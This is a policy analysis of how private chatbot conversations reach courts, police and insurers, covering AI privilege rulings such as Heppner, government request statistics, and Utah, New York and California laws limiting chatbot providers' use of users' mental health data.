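*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes the case of a teenager known as R.K.C., who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their apps had caused years of addiction and mental health problems. The defence put his private ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a $1 million settlement. R.K.C. settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against Meta. His lawyer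 said that the logs had "no bearing" on the outcome.

### Which insurers may price on mental health

If an insurer had Ruth's longitudinal profile, the type of policy would determine how the insurer could use it. The table gives the general rules in the United States, though state laws vary.

| Type of insurance | Can the insurer charge an individual more for a mental health condition? |
| --- | --- |
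| Health, bought individually or through a small employer | No. Premiums can vary only by age, area, tobacco use and whether the plan covers a family |
| Health, through a large employer | No, but the whole group's premium can reflect its past claims |
| Short-term health | Generally yes |
| Life | Generally yes |
| Disability | Generally yes for individual policies, and many policies limit benefits for mental illness to two years |
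| Long-term care | Generally yes |

In the United States, what someone tells a chatbot is unlikely to raise their ordinary health insurance premium. The risk is greater for life and disability cover. State laws generally require price differences to reflect real differences in risk, but an insurer with good statistics on depression can meet that requirement.

Since November 2023, Colorado has also required life insurers to report how they review their AI models and their use of outside consumer data, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). This data can include social media and purchasing habits. A mood score bought from a broker would probably fall under these rules, which require oversight but do not ban the use of outside data.

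Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance are high-risk. From 2 December 2027, the same high-risk duties apply to them as to emotion recognition systems, and insurers must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using them. The emotion recognition rules cover only systems that use biometric data, but the insurance duties would also cover a pricing model that used moods inferred from typed words. It is less clear whether they cover disability insurance, which the Act does not name. The GDPR's restrictions on health data also apply.

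### The argument from adverse selection

Insurers argue that they need to know what applicants know about their own health. Otherwise people at high risk will buy more cover at prices that don't reflect that risk, which economists call adverse selection.

Suppose 1,000 people want $100,000 of life cover for a year. The chance of dying is 1 in 1,000 for 900 of them and 5 in 1,000 for the other 100. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $140 to cover its expected claims, although cover for a low-risk person costs only $100. If half the low-risk people decide that this is too expensive and leave, the break-even price rises to:

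(450 × $100 + 100 × $500) / 550 ≈ $173

More low-risk people may then leave, and the price rises again. Insurers can fairly say that their other customers pay the cost of ignoring risk.

Adverse selection is a good argument for asking applicants direct questions about their health and requiring honest answers, but a weak one for mining their chats, because it requires the applicant to know something that the insurer doesn't. If a model infers from a customer's late-night messages that she may be relapsing, and she hasn't realised it herself, she can't have exploited that knowledge when she bought the policy, and the insurer would be the one with hidden information.

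Evidence that adverse selection is a serious problem in life insurance is also mixed. In 1999 John Cawley and Tomas Philipson found no sign of it among American buyers. In 2009 Daifeng He found that people who bought cover were more likely to die in the following years than similar people who didn't. Even if the 2009 finding is right, insurers could make the problem worse by using chats. People who feared a higher premium might stop confiding in chatbots or avoid getting a diagnosis, and some of them would get sicker.

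### How courts and police obtain chats

Investigators and private litigants have several ways to get a chat record. A subpoena is a formal demand for records or testimony, which a prosecutor or lawyer can often issue without a judge's approval. To get a search warrant, police must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. Discovery is the process in a civil case that requires the two sides to give each other relevant evidence on request.

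Police often don't need a legal order to read someone's chats, because the person consents to a search. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people agree when police ask for access to their phones. Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri suspected of damaging 17 cars, let officers search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT, at about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, how much trouble he was in and whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty.

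#### Whether the provider can refuse

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what email and storage companies can disclose. Where it applies, a company generally can't give a private litigant the contents of a user's communications without consent, so the litigant has to request them from the user. Whether the Act covers chatbots is disputed, since Congress wrote it long before people commonly discussed their personal problems with them.

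OpenAI relied on the Act to try to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations sealed. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December, while the two sides work out how to seal conversations about making weapons. She refused to redact possible sexual content, because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health.

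The court found only that OpenAI had failed to prove that the Act applied in this case, so the Act could still cover chatbots in other cases. But if other courts agree with Corley, users will lose one of the main legal protections that keep other people's lawyers from obtaining their chats.

A user's chats can also be disclosed in a lawsuit the user is not part of. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A California judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). He had recently left a mental health facility, so the logs may have been very sensitive, but they were the best evidence of the danger to her.

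OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses anything in response to a civil demand, where this is legal and appropriate. It may also object if a litigant hasn't first tried to get the chats from the user. This is sensible because the user is better placed than OpenAI to argue that a conversation is irrelevant or private.

The Fourth Amendment may give users some protection against government demands, since it generally requires a warrant for a search. But under the third-party doctrine, people can lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to records of a phone's location, partly because carrying a phone is hardly voluntary. Someone who uses a chatbot because she can't afford a therapist could make a similar argument, but it is harder to win because she chooses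 what to type.

#### How often governments ask

OpenAI divides government requests into requests for content (such as conversations), requests for other data (such as a name or email address), and emergency requests.

| Requests received by OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Other data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

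According to the latest figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests in the second half of 2025, affecting 84 accounts. Content requests had increased about elevenfold in 18 months. OpenAI granted only one of ten emergency requests, which suggests that it doesn't simply accept officials' claims of urgency. Anthropic received far fewer demands in the same six months. It provided data in response to both content requests it received, which covered eight accounts, and to 7 of 20 requests for other data.

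Because so many people use ChatGPT, the chance that a government will demand a particular person's chats is tiny. The totals for government demands leave out conversations that police find on phones, those that private litigants obtain, and OpenAI's own reports to the police, of which there were more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. If a user describes violent plans, OpenAI may be more likely to report the user than the police are to demand the chats.

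### Whether AI conversations are privileged

A legal privilege lets someone keep certain communications out of legal proceedings, even if they are relevant. American law protects confidential conversations with a lawyer about legal advice. Since *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), federal courts have also protected confidential conversations with a psychotherapist during treatment. The work product doctrine separately protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

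In February 2026, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) issued what appears to be the first ruling on whether a person's own AI chats are privileged, in *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation and used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. Heppner argued that they were privileged because he had prepared them to talk to his lawyers.

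Rakoff rejected this for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice in the relevant sense, since his lawyers hadn't told him to and Claude disclaims giving it. Rakoff considered the third a closer question than the other two. He also denied work product protection, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reveal his lawyers' strategy. A jury convicted Heppner in May.

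In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, Roth and Wexler (2026) argue that Rakoff misread the law. Courts already protect some conversations with people who aren't lawyers, such as interpreters and accountants, if a client needs their help to get legal advice. It doesn't matter whether the lawyer or the client brought them in. A client who needs a chatbot to organise facts for an overworked public defender could meet the same test. Roth and Wexler accept that Heppner might still have lost, because he might not have needed Claude to get legal advice.

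They also dispute Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy. Clients have to take reasonable steps to keep a conversation confidential, but they don't normally have to study the technical small print of an online service. This seems right, since few users understand what chatbot companies do with their data. Otherwise a user could lose a privilege because of a default setting she never noticed.

Other courts have been more willing to treat AI chats as work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a federal court in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself disclose how she had used ChatGPT in her case. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* explains that the request was late and also sought her own analysis of the case. The court held that using ChatGPT had not waived her work-product protection. A federal court in Colorado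 took a similar view in *Morgan v. V2X* (2026). In June a Texas judge ruled that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations can qualify as work product if they were prepared in anticipation of litigation, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In On Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).

Privilege also has limited effect against a warrant. In *United States v. Kim*, another New York case from June 2026, the defendant tried to block a warrant for his ChatGPT prompts, arguing that they were connected to his communications with his lawyers. The judge refused to block it. Roth and Wexler explain that privilege doesn't stop the government from seizing material under a valid warrant, though it can limit what investigators may read afterwards.

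None of these rulings would help Ruth keep her June message out of court, because she was not preparing for a lawsuit and a chatbot is not a licensed therapist. In *Heppner*, Rakoff also quoted a January 2026 decision in the New York Times litigation, which held that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a chatbot company that routinely keeps them.

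### The proposal for an AI privilege

In June 2025 Sam Altman suggested that the law might need an "AI privilege". He wrote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". A broad privilege would protect any private conversation with a chatbot, while a narrower one would cover only those in which someone seeks legal, medical or emotional help.

Fairness is a good reason to consider the narrower version. A woman who can afford only a chatbot may tell it the same things about her depression that she would tell a therapist, and for the same reasons. In a custody dispute, her husband's lawyer can ask for the whole conversation, whereas with a therapist she could have some confidence that the lawyer wouldn't read her words aloud.

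Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, replies that the law protects relationships, not functions. Therapists and lawyers have enforceable duties of confidentiality and can lose their licences, while a chatbot has neither duties nor a licence to lose, and its provider can change the terms. He would address the lack of affordable therapy by improving access to care. He also doubts that a privilege would make people more candid, since they already confide in services that have none, and Elon University's survey supports him on this.

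The boundaries would also be hard to draw. Ruth might begin by planning a meal and end by describing her grief, and a court would have to decide where the protected part started. Robbins warns that people could pass incriminating material through a chatbot to hide it. Courts could reduce this problem with exceptions, such as the existing one for conversations that further a crime or fraud, but the parties could then dispute whether each exception applied.

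Who holds the privilege matters even more. Normally the patient, not her therapist, decides whether to waive it. If users held an AI privilege, Ruth could keep her chats out of a custody case but release them if she sued OpenAI. If OpenAI could use the privilege for its own benefit, it could hide evidence of what its chatbot had told her. The company has an interest in holding the privilege because it is defending lawsuits in which chats are central evidence. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI cited privacy law in British Columbia as a reason to keep the logs sealed, but Corley noted that no individual or organisation there had asserted a privacy interest. A law would have to specify who decides after a user dies, and it should not give that decision to the company.

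Even a well-designed privilege would do little to keep mood data from insurers. It would restrict evidence in legal proceedings, but it wouldn't stop a company from selling the data or an insurer from asking an applicant for her chats. It would probably also fail in many injury and disability cases, because people who sue over their mental health often lose even the privilege that covers talks with a therapist.

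Robbins prefers laws that make chatbot companies keep mental health conversations confidential. These laws would limit how long companies store the conversations and what else they use them for, and would allow access in emergencies and serious cases under a judge's supervision. They would help far more people than a privilege would, since most users will never be in a lawsuit. But they wouldn't help the mother in the custody dispute, because her husband's lawyer could demand the chats from her directly.

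Judges can already seal records, inspect them privately or limit a request to relevant dates. *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) proposes work product protection for people who represent themselves, and suggests that judges could also exclude AI conversations under Rule 403, a federal rule that lets them keep out evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. A message that a parent wrote at 2 a.m. during a bad week could meet that test, but she would have to hand it over before she could ask the judge to exclude it.

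A narrow privilege for emotional support, held by the user, would be a useful addition to confidentiality laws. It should not apply when the user makes their own mental health an issue in a case, and it should never let a provider withhold evidence about its product. Legislators could start with services that people use specifically for mental health support, because a conversation's purpose is easier to identify there than in a general assistant.

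## Laws that limit what chatbot providers may do with the data

Most American chatbot laws require companies to tell users that the chatbot isn't human, or to respond when someone mentions suicide. Few restrict what companies do with the records. Laws in Utah, New York and California do, but mainly for children and people who use mental health chatbots. If a general assistant stores a "low mood" tag about an adult, these laws usually won't limit what the company does with it, so that person's protection depends on general privacy law.

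### How common data limits are

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Earlier that year, *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) listed 98 in 34 states.

*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the provisions in these bills into six types: transparency, age checks, content safety and crisis response, limits on professional services such as therapy, data protection, and liability. The data provisions range from encryption to bans on selling chat logs or using them for advertising. A "smaller subset" of the bills would restrict training on minors' data.

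Of the 16 enacted laws that Gluck and Fryc listed in August, 14 required regular disclosures, such as a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. California's SB 243 and New York's 2025 law on AI companions combine such reminders with crisis referrals, but neither restricts selling chats, training models on them or using them to choose advertisements. Disclosure rules are probably easier to pass because they cost companies little, while limits on data use can affect their income.

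### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

Utah's law took effect in May 2025. It grew partly out of the state's supervised trial of a mental health chatbot for students, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot by two conditions. First, it uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones people have with a therapist. Second, either the company presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would believe that it can. Software that only plays scripted meditations, or only matches users with a human therapist, doesn't count.

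The company behind such a chatbot may not sell or share its users' health information or anything they type. The law defines health information as any information that relates to someone's physical or mental health, which is broad enough to cover an inferred mood as well as a diagnosis. There are three exceptions:

- A health care provider can request the information with the user's consent.
- A health plan can receive it at the user's request.
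- A contractor can receive what it needs to make the chatbot work, if both companies follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules.

The third exception is useful because it applies HIPAA's standards to companies that HIPAA normally leaves out.

The exceptions mention health information but not other user input, so on a literal reading a company could send its hosting firm a message about depression but not one unrelated to health. Regulators are unlikely to enforce that. A more serious gap is that nothing in the chapter lets a company tell a friend or the police that a user is about to harm herself, although other laws may permit it. The chapter also has no exception for the sale of a business, which could matter for Character.AI's therapist characters if Utah treated them as mental health chatbots.

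A company may advertise during a conversation if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. It may not use what someone types to choose the product or tailor the advertisement, but it may use it to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. A chatbot that detected a user's despair could therefore offer her a paid subscription when she may find it especially hard to refuse.

Utah does not limit how much data these companies collect or how long they keep it, and they can train their own models on it. The state's consumer protection division enforces the law with fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and the law gives users no right to sue. WSGR Data Advisor's *Utah Enacts Mental Health Chatbot Law* (2025) interprets the law as aimed mainly at the operator of the consumer-facing website, but finds some ambiguity about companies that don't deal with consumers directly, which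 could include the developer of the language model behind a therapy app.

### New York's law on minors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's youth chatbot safety law on 28 October 2026 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). From 1 January 2027, it will ban 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors, such as claiming to be human, flattering the user and promoting self-harm.

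New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the version that became law, bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters if it acquired the information more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday evening that she can't stop crying. The chatbot can take this into account for up to 12 hours in that conversation. If she starts a new one on Tuesday, it can't use what she said, even if she would like it to. It also can't open by asking how she feels, because the law separately bans unprompted questions about emotions.

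Politicians have described this rule as stronger than it is. Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" about minors' health. *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, the sponsor's announcement from the New York State Senate, describes a ban on "storing and use". The signed text bans only the use of the information during an interaction. The company can still keep Monday's message on its servers, and the law doesn't mention selling it or training on it.

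The memory rule is also too strict because it has no exception for safety. If ChatGPT used a safety summary about a teenager in New York, it would be using information about her mental health from an earlier session. New York's older law still requires crisis detection, but a company could comply by checking each conversation separately. The memory rule is meant to stop chatbots from exploiting a child's sadness, and it should not prevent them from using the fact that she was suicidal the day before. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law, and a safety exception would be a good use of that power if the text allows one.

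The law applies to general assistants as well as companion chatbots. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, as well as customer service and technical tools that can't discuss other topics. For other chatbots, the ban covers every user unless the company has checked that the person is an adult. A company therefore has to check Ruth's age or give her the version for minors.

Justine Gluck, of the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, the "matters personal to the user" in the memory rule clearly include a breakup, but they might also include her favourite football team.

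The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Such an order may do little to protect mood data, because the law doesn't prohibit companies from collecting it.

Users can't sue under the law, although the first version of the bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have let them. That version would also have made courts presume that a chatbot that encouraged a user's self-harm had contributed to it, unless the company proved otherwise. Dropping the right to sue weakens the law, since one office can pursue only a few cases. Maine's attorney general, Aaron Frey, wrote that private lawsuits have a "significant deterrent effect", according to StateScoop.

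### California's Adam's Law

California has the broadest data rules of the three states. Its governor signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026, and the main data rules start in July 2027. The statute covers companion chatbots used by anyone under 18 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

Companies will have to switch off "persistent conversational memory" for children by default, and only a parent with a linked account can switch it on. Users aged 16 or 17 can still reopen old conversations, provided the company doesn't use them to build lasting profiles of those users. Unlike New York, California exempts information necessary for a child's safety, so a chatbot could still use a note about suicidal intent.

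The law bans selling personal information that a companion chatbot gathers from a child. Companies may use or share it only as necessary to provide or maintain the product the child requested, to protect safety and security, or to comply with the law and defend legal claims. This probably rules out training a future model on a child's chats, but the law doesn't ban it explicitly, and a company could argue that training helps "maintain" the product.

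Companies may not target advertisements using personal information from a child's chats. They can still base advertisements on an interest in goods or services that the child expresses in the current session. A boy who asks about running shoes could see an advertisement for them, but the company couldn't add his interest to a profile.

California also requires companies to keep some data. If a company tells a parent about a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or learns that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records and not delete the account for at least three years. The records could help a family prove what the chatbot said. But a girl who recovers may not want a company to hold her worst conversations until she is an adult, and the law doesn't let her have the account deleted earlier.

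Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over some violations, including those of the memory rule, but only public prosecutors can sue over the sale of children's data. Anyone claiming emotional harm must show serious distress, which would be hard to prove in most privacy cases.

| | Utah | New York | California (SB 1119) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users protected | Users of mental health chatbots | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | Under-18s |
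| Limit on collecting mood data | None | None | None |
| Memory of moods | No limit | Same session only, for up to 12 hours | Off by default, except for safety |
| Sale and sharing | Banned, with exceptions | No rule | Sale banned, sharing limited |
| Advertisements based on chats | Banned, except to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself | No rule | Mostly banned |
| Training | No rule for the company's own models | No rule | Probably restricted |
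| Deletion | No rule | Only for age-check data | Three-year minimum for some self-harm records |
| Users' right to sue | No | No | For some violations, but not for sale |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |

### A "low mood" tag about an adult

Suppose Ruth's general-purpose chatbot infers from her messages that her mood has been low since March, and stores that inference as a tag. The legal limits on what the provider may do with the tag depend on where she lives.

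| Law | Does it cover the tag? | Effect if it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utah's law | Probably not | The company can't sell or share the tag, but can keep it |
| New York's law | Only until the company checks that Ruth is an adult | The chatbot can't use the tag in later sessions |
| California's SB 1119 | Only if the company applies the children's rules to everyone | Memory is off by default, and the company can't sell the tag |
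| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Probably | The company needs consent for collection beyond what the service requires, and for sharing |
| GDPR | Probably | The company normally needs explicit consent |

Of the chatbot laws, Utah's comes closest to protecting Ruth, who is an adult, but it probably doesn't cover a general assistant. Her lawyer could argue that a reasonable person would expect the assistant to help with depression, given how many people use one that way. The company would reply that it advertises help with work and homework and tells users the assistant is not a therapist. The law therefore gives companies a reason to avoid therapeutic claims while still letting users confide the same things.

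In New York, the company would have only a weak argument that it didn't acquire the tag "from the user". Its own system produced the tag, but did so from what Ruth wrote. But an age check would end her protection under the law.

The two general privacy laws do better because they define health data by what the data reveals, not by the type of product or the user's age. To protect adults, a state could extend Utah's bans on sale and advertising to any chatbot that stores inferences about a user's mental health, no matter how the company markets the chatbot.

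### What regulators have done

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders asked, among other things, how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. The FTC issued them under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

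DLA Piper (2025) warned that such studies often take years. In June 2026 the FTC's report was still forthcoming, according to MLex (2026), and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, signalled that the agency would be cautious about enforcement at first. The report could be valuable because the FTC can demand internal records that outside researchers never see. If the FTC published how often companies' safety classifiers are wrong, legislators could judge whether keeping the scores is worth the harm.

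The FTC has also opened a separate investigation into possible harm to consumers more generally, which is not the outcome of the companion study. CBS News reported the investigation in autumn 2026 (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*), and the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October (Washenko, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

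States have been quicker to sue, mostly under general consumer and privacy laws. In June 2025 Utah sued Snap, partly over My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. The complaint alleged that Snap had not properly told users how it collected their data or let them opt out of sharing sensitive data. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies under its consumer protection law and its new data protection act, alleging that the company had endangered children and exploited their personal data. The company's bankruptcy wouldn't normally stop Kentucky from pursuing the case, but the state would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy process.

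In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Meta and Character.AI, noting that chatbots claim to be confidential while the companies' terms allow them to log conversations and use them for advertising and development. A case over promises of privacy may be the easiest kind of privacy case to win, because the state only has to prove that the company misled people, not that an inferred mood is health data.

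South Korea provides one of the clearest precedents outside the United States on training chatbots with users' data. In 2021 its data protection regulator penalised Scatter Lab, which had trained a companion chatbot called Lee Luda on private messages that about 600,000 people had submitted to its other apps, including one that analysed romantic relationships. The regulator found that a general statement about developing new services did not give the company valid consent for this use. The penalties came to about 103 million won, or roughly $90,000, much less than Italy's fine against the maker of Replika, but the principle applies directly to a provider that reuses conversations about grief.

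In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator required four companion chatbot companies to explain how they protect children. It asked mainly about harmful content, so the answers may contain little about data retention or sale.

### Whether age checks cost more privacy than they save

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for an American technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media laws and prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Another objection is privacy, because a company may end up holding users' identity documents alongside their most private conversations. In 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had used to review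 appeals about age.

New York's law addresses part of this objection. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either doesn't require a government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information they collect for the check immediately afterwards and can't use it for anything else. But if a company estimates age from conversations it already holds, the deletion rule probably wouldn't cover those conversations, because the company didn't collect them to check age.

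California handles this better, because a company can rely on an age bracket from the user's device or app store instead of asking to see a document. It can also skip the age check and apply the children's protections to everyone. Ruth would then start with memory off, and nobody could sell her chats or use personal information from them to target advertisements. Companies that make money from personalisation will probably prefer to check ages, but being allowed to skip the check weakens their claim that the law forces them to collect more data.

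### Fragmentation and the push for a federal rule

Companies also object to following different rules in each state. Ambrose warns that differing state laws would complicate compliance without properly protecting children. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, opposed New York's bill and argued that state rules on digital services can affect its members nationwide. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State complained that an earlier version of the bill would cover tutoring tools, coding assistants and customer service bots.

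Legislators partly addressed the last complaint by exempting some single-purpose tools, but a homework tutor that also chats about a pupil's weekend is still covered. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, replied more broadly in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that legislators can't keep telling parents that they aren't taking their children's safety seriously. That is a good reason to act, but it doesn't explain why each state should act differently.

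Data limits are easier to combine across states than other rules. Reminders that must appear hourly in one state and every three hours in another need separate settings, but a company that never sells chats or uses them to target advertisements can satisfy even the strictest state with one national policy. Memory is harder because California lets parents switch it on and allows its use for safety, while New York does neither. A company would have to either run two systems or apply New York's rule nationally, and the second option would leave teenagers in other states without safety summaries.

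Congress could set a single national standard, but attempts to override state laws have struggled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft legislation overriding them. The order can't itself repeal state laws. It excluded child safety laws from the proposed override, so Utah's protections for adults would be more vulnerable than New York's or California's protections for children. By June 2026, MLex described the efforts to block states as faltering.

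By August 2026 the House had passed the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act, according to Gluck and Fryc's tracker. Zweifel-Keegan describes the chatbot bill in the KIDS package as a federal standard with transparency rules, breaks after three hours of continuous use, and mental health safeguards. None of these requirements limits what a company does with its records.

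The effect of any federal law on mood data will depend on whether it lets states keep stricter rules. If it does, the House's standard would add protection in states that have no chatbot law and leave California's ban on selling children's data in place. If it doesn't, the standard could remove that ban without replacing it. Companies have a fair case for one national rule, but it would be much stronger if the rule they supported also limited the sale of adults' and children's data and its use in advertising and training.
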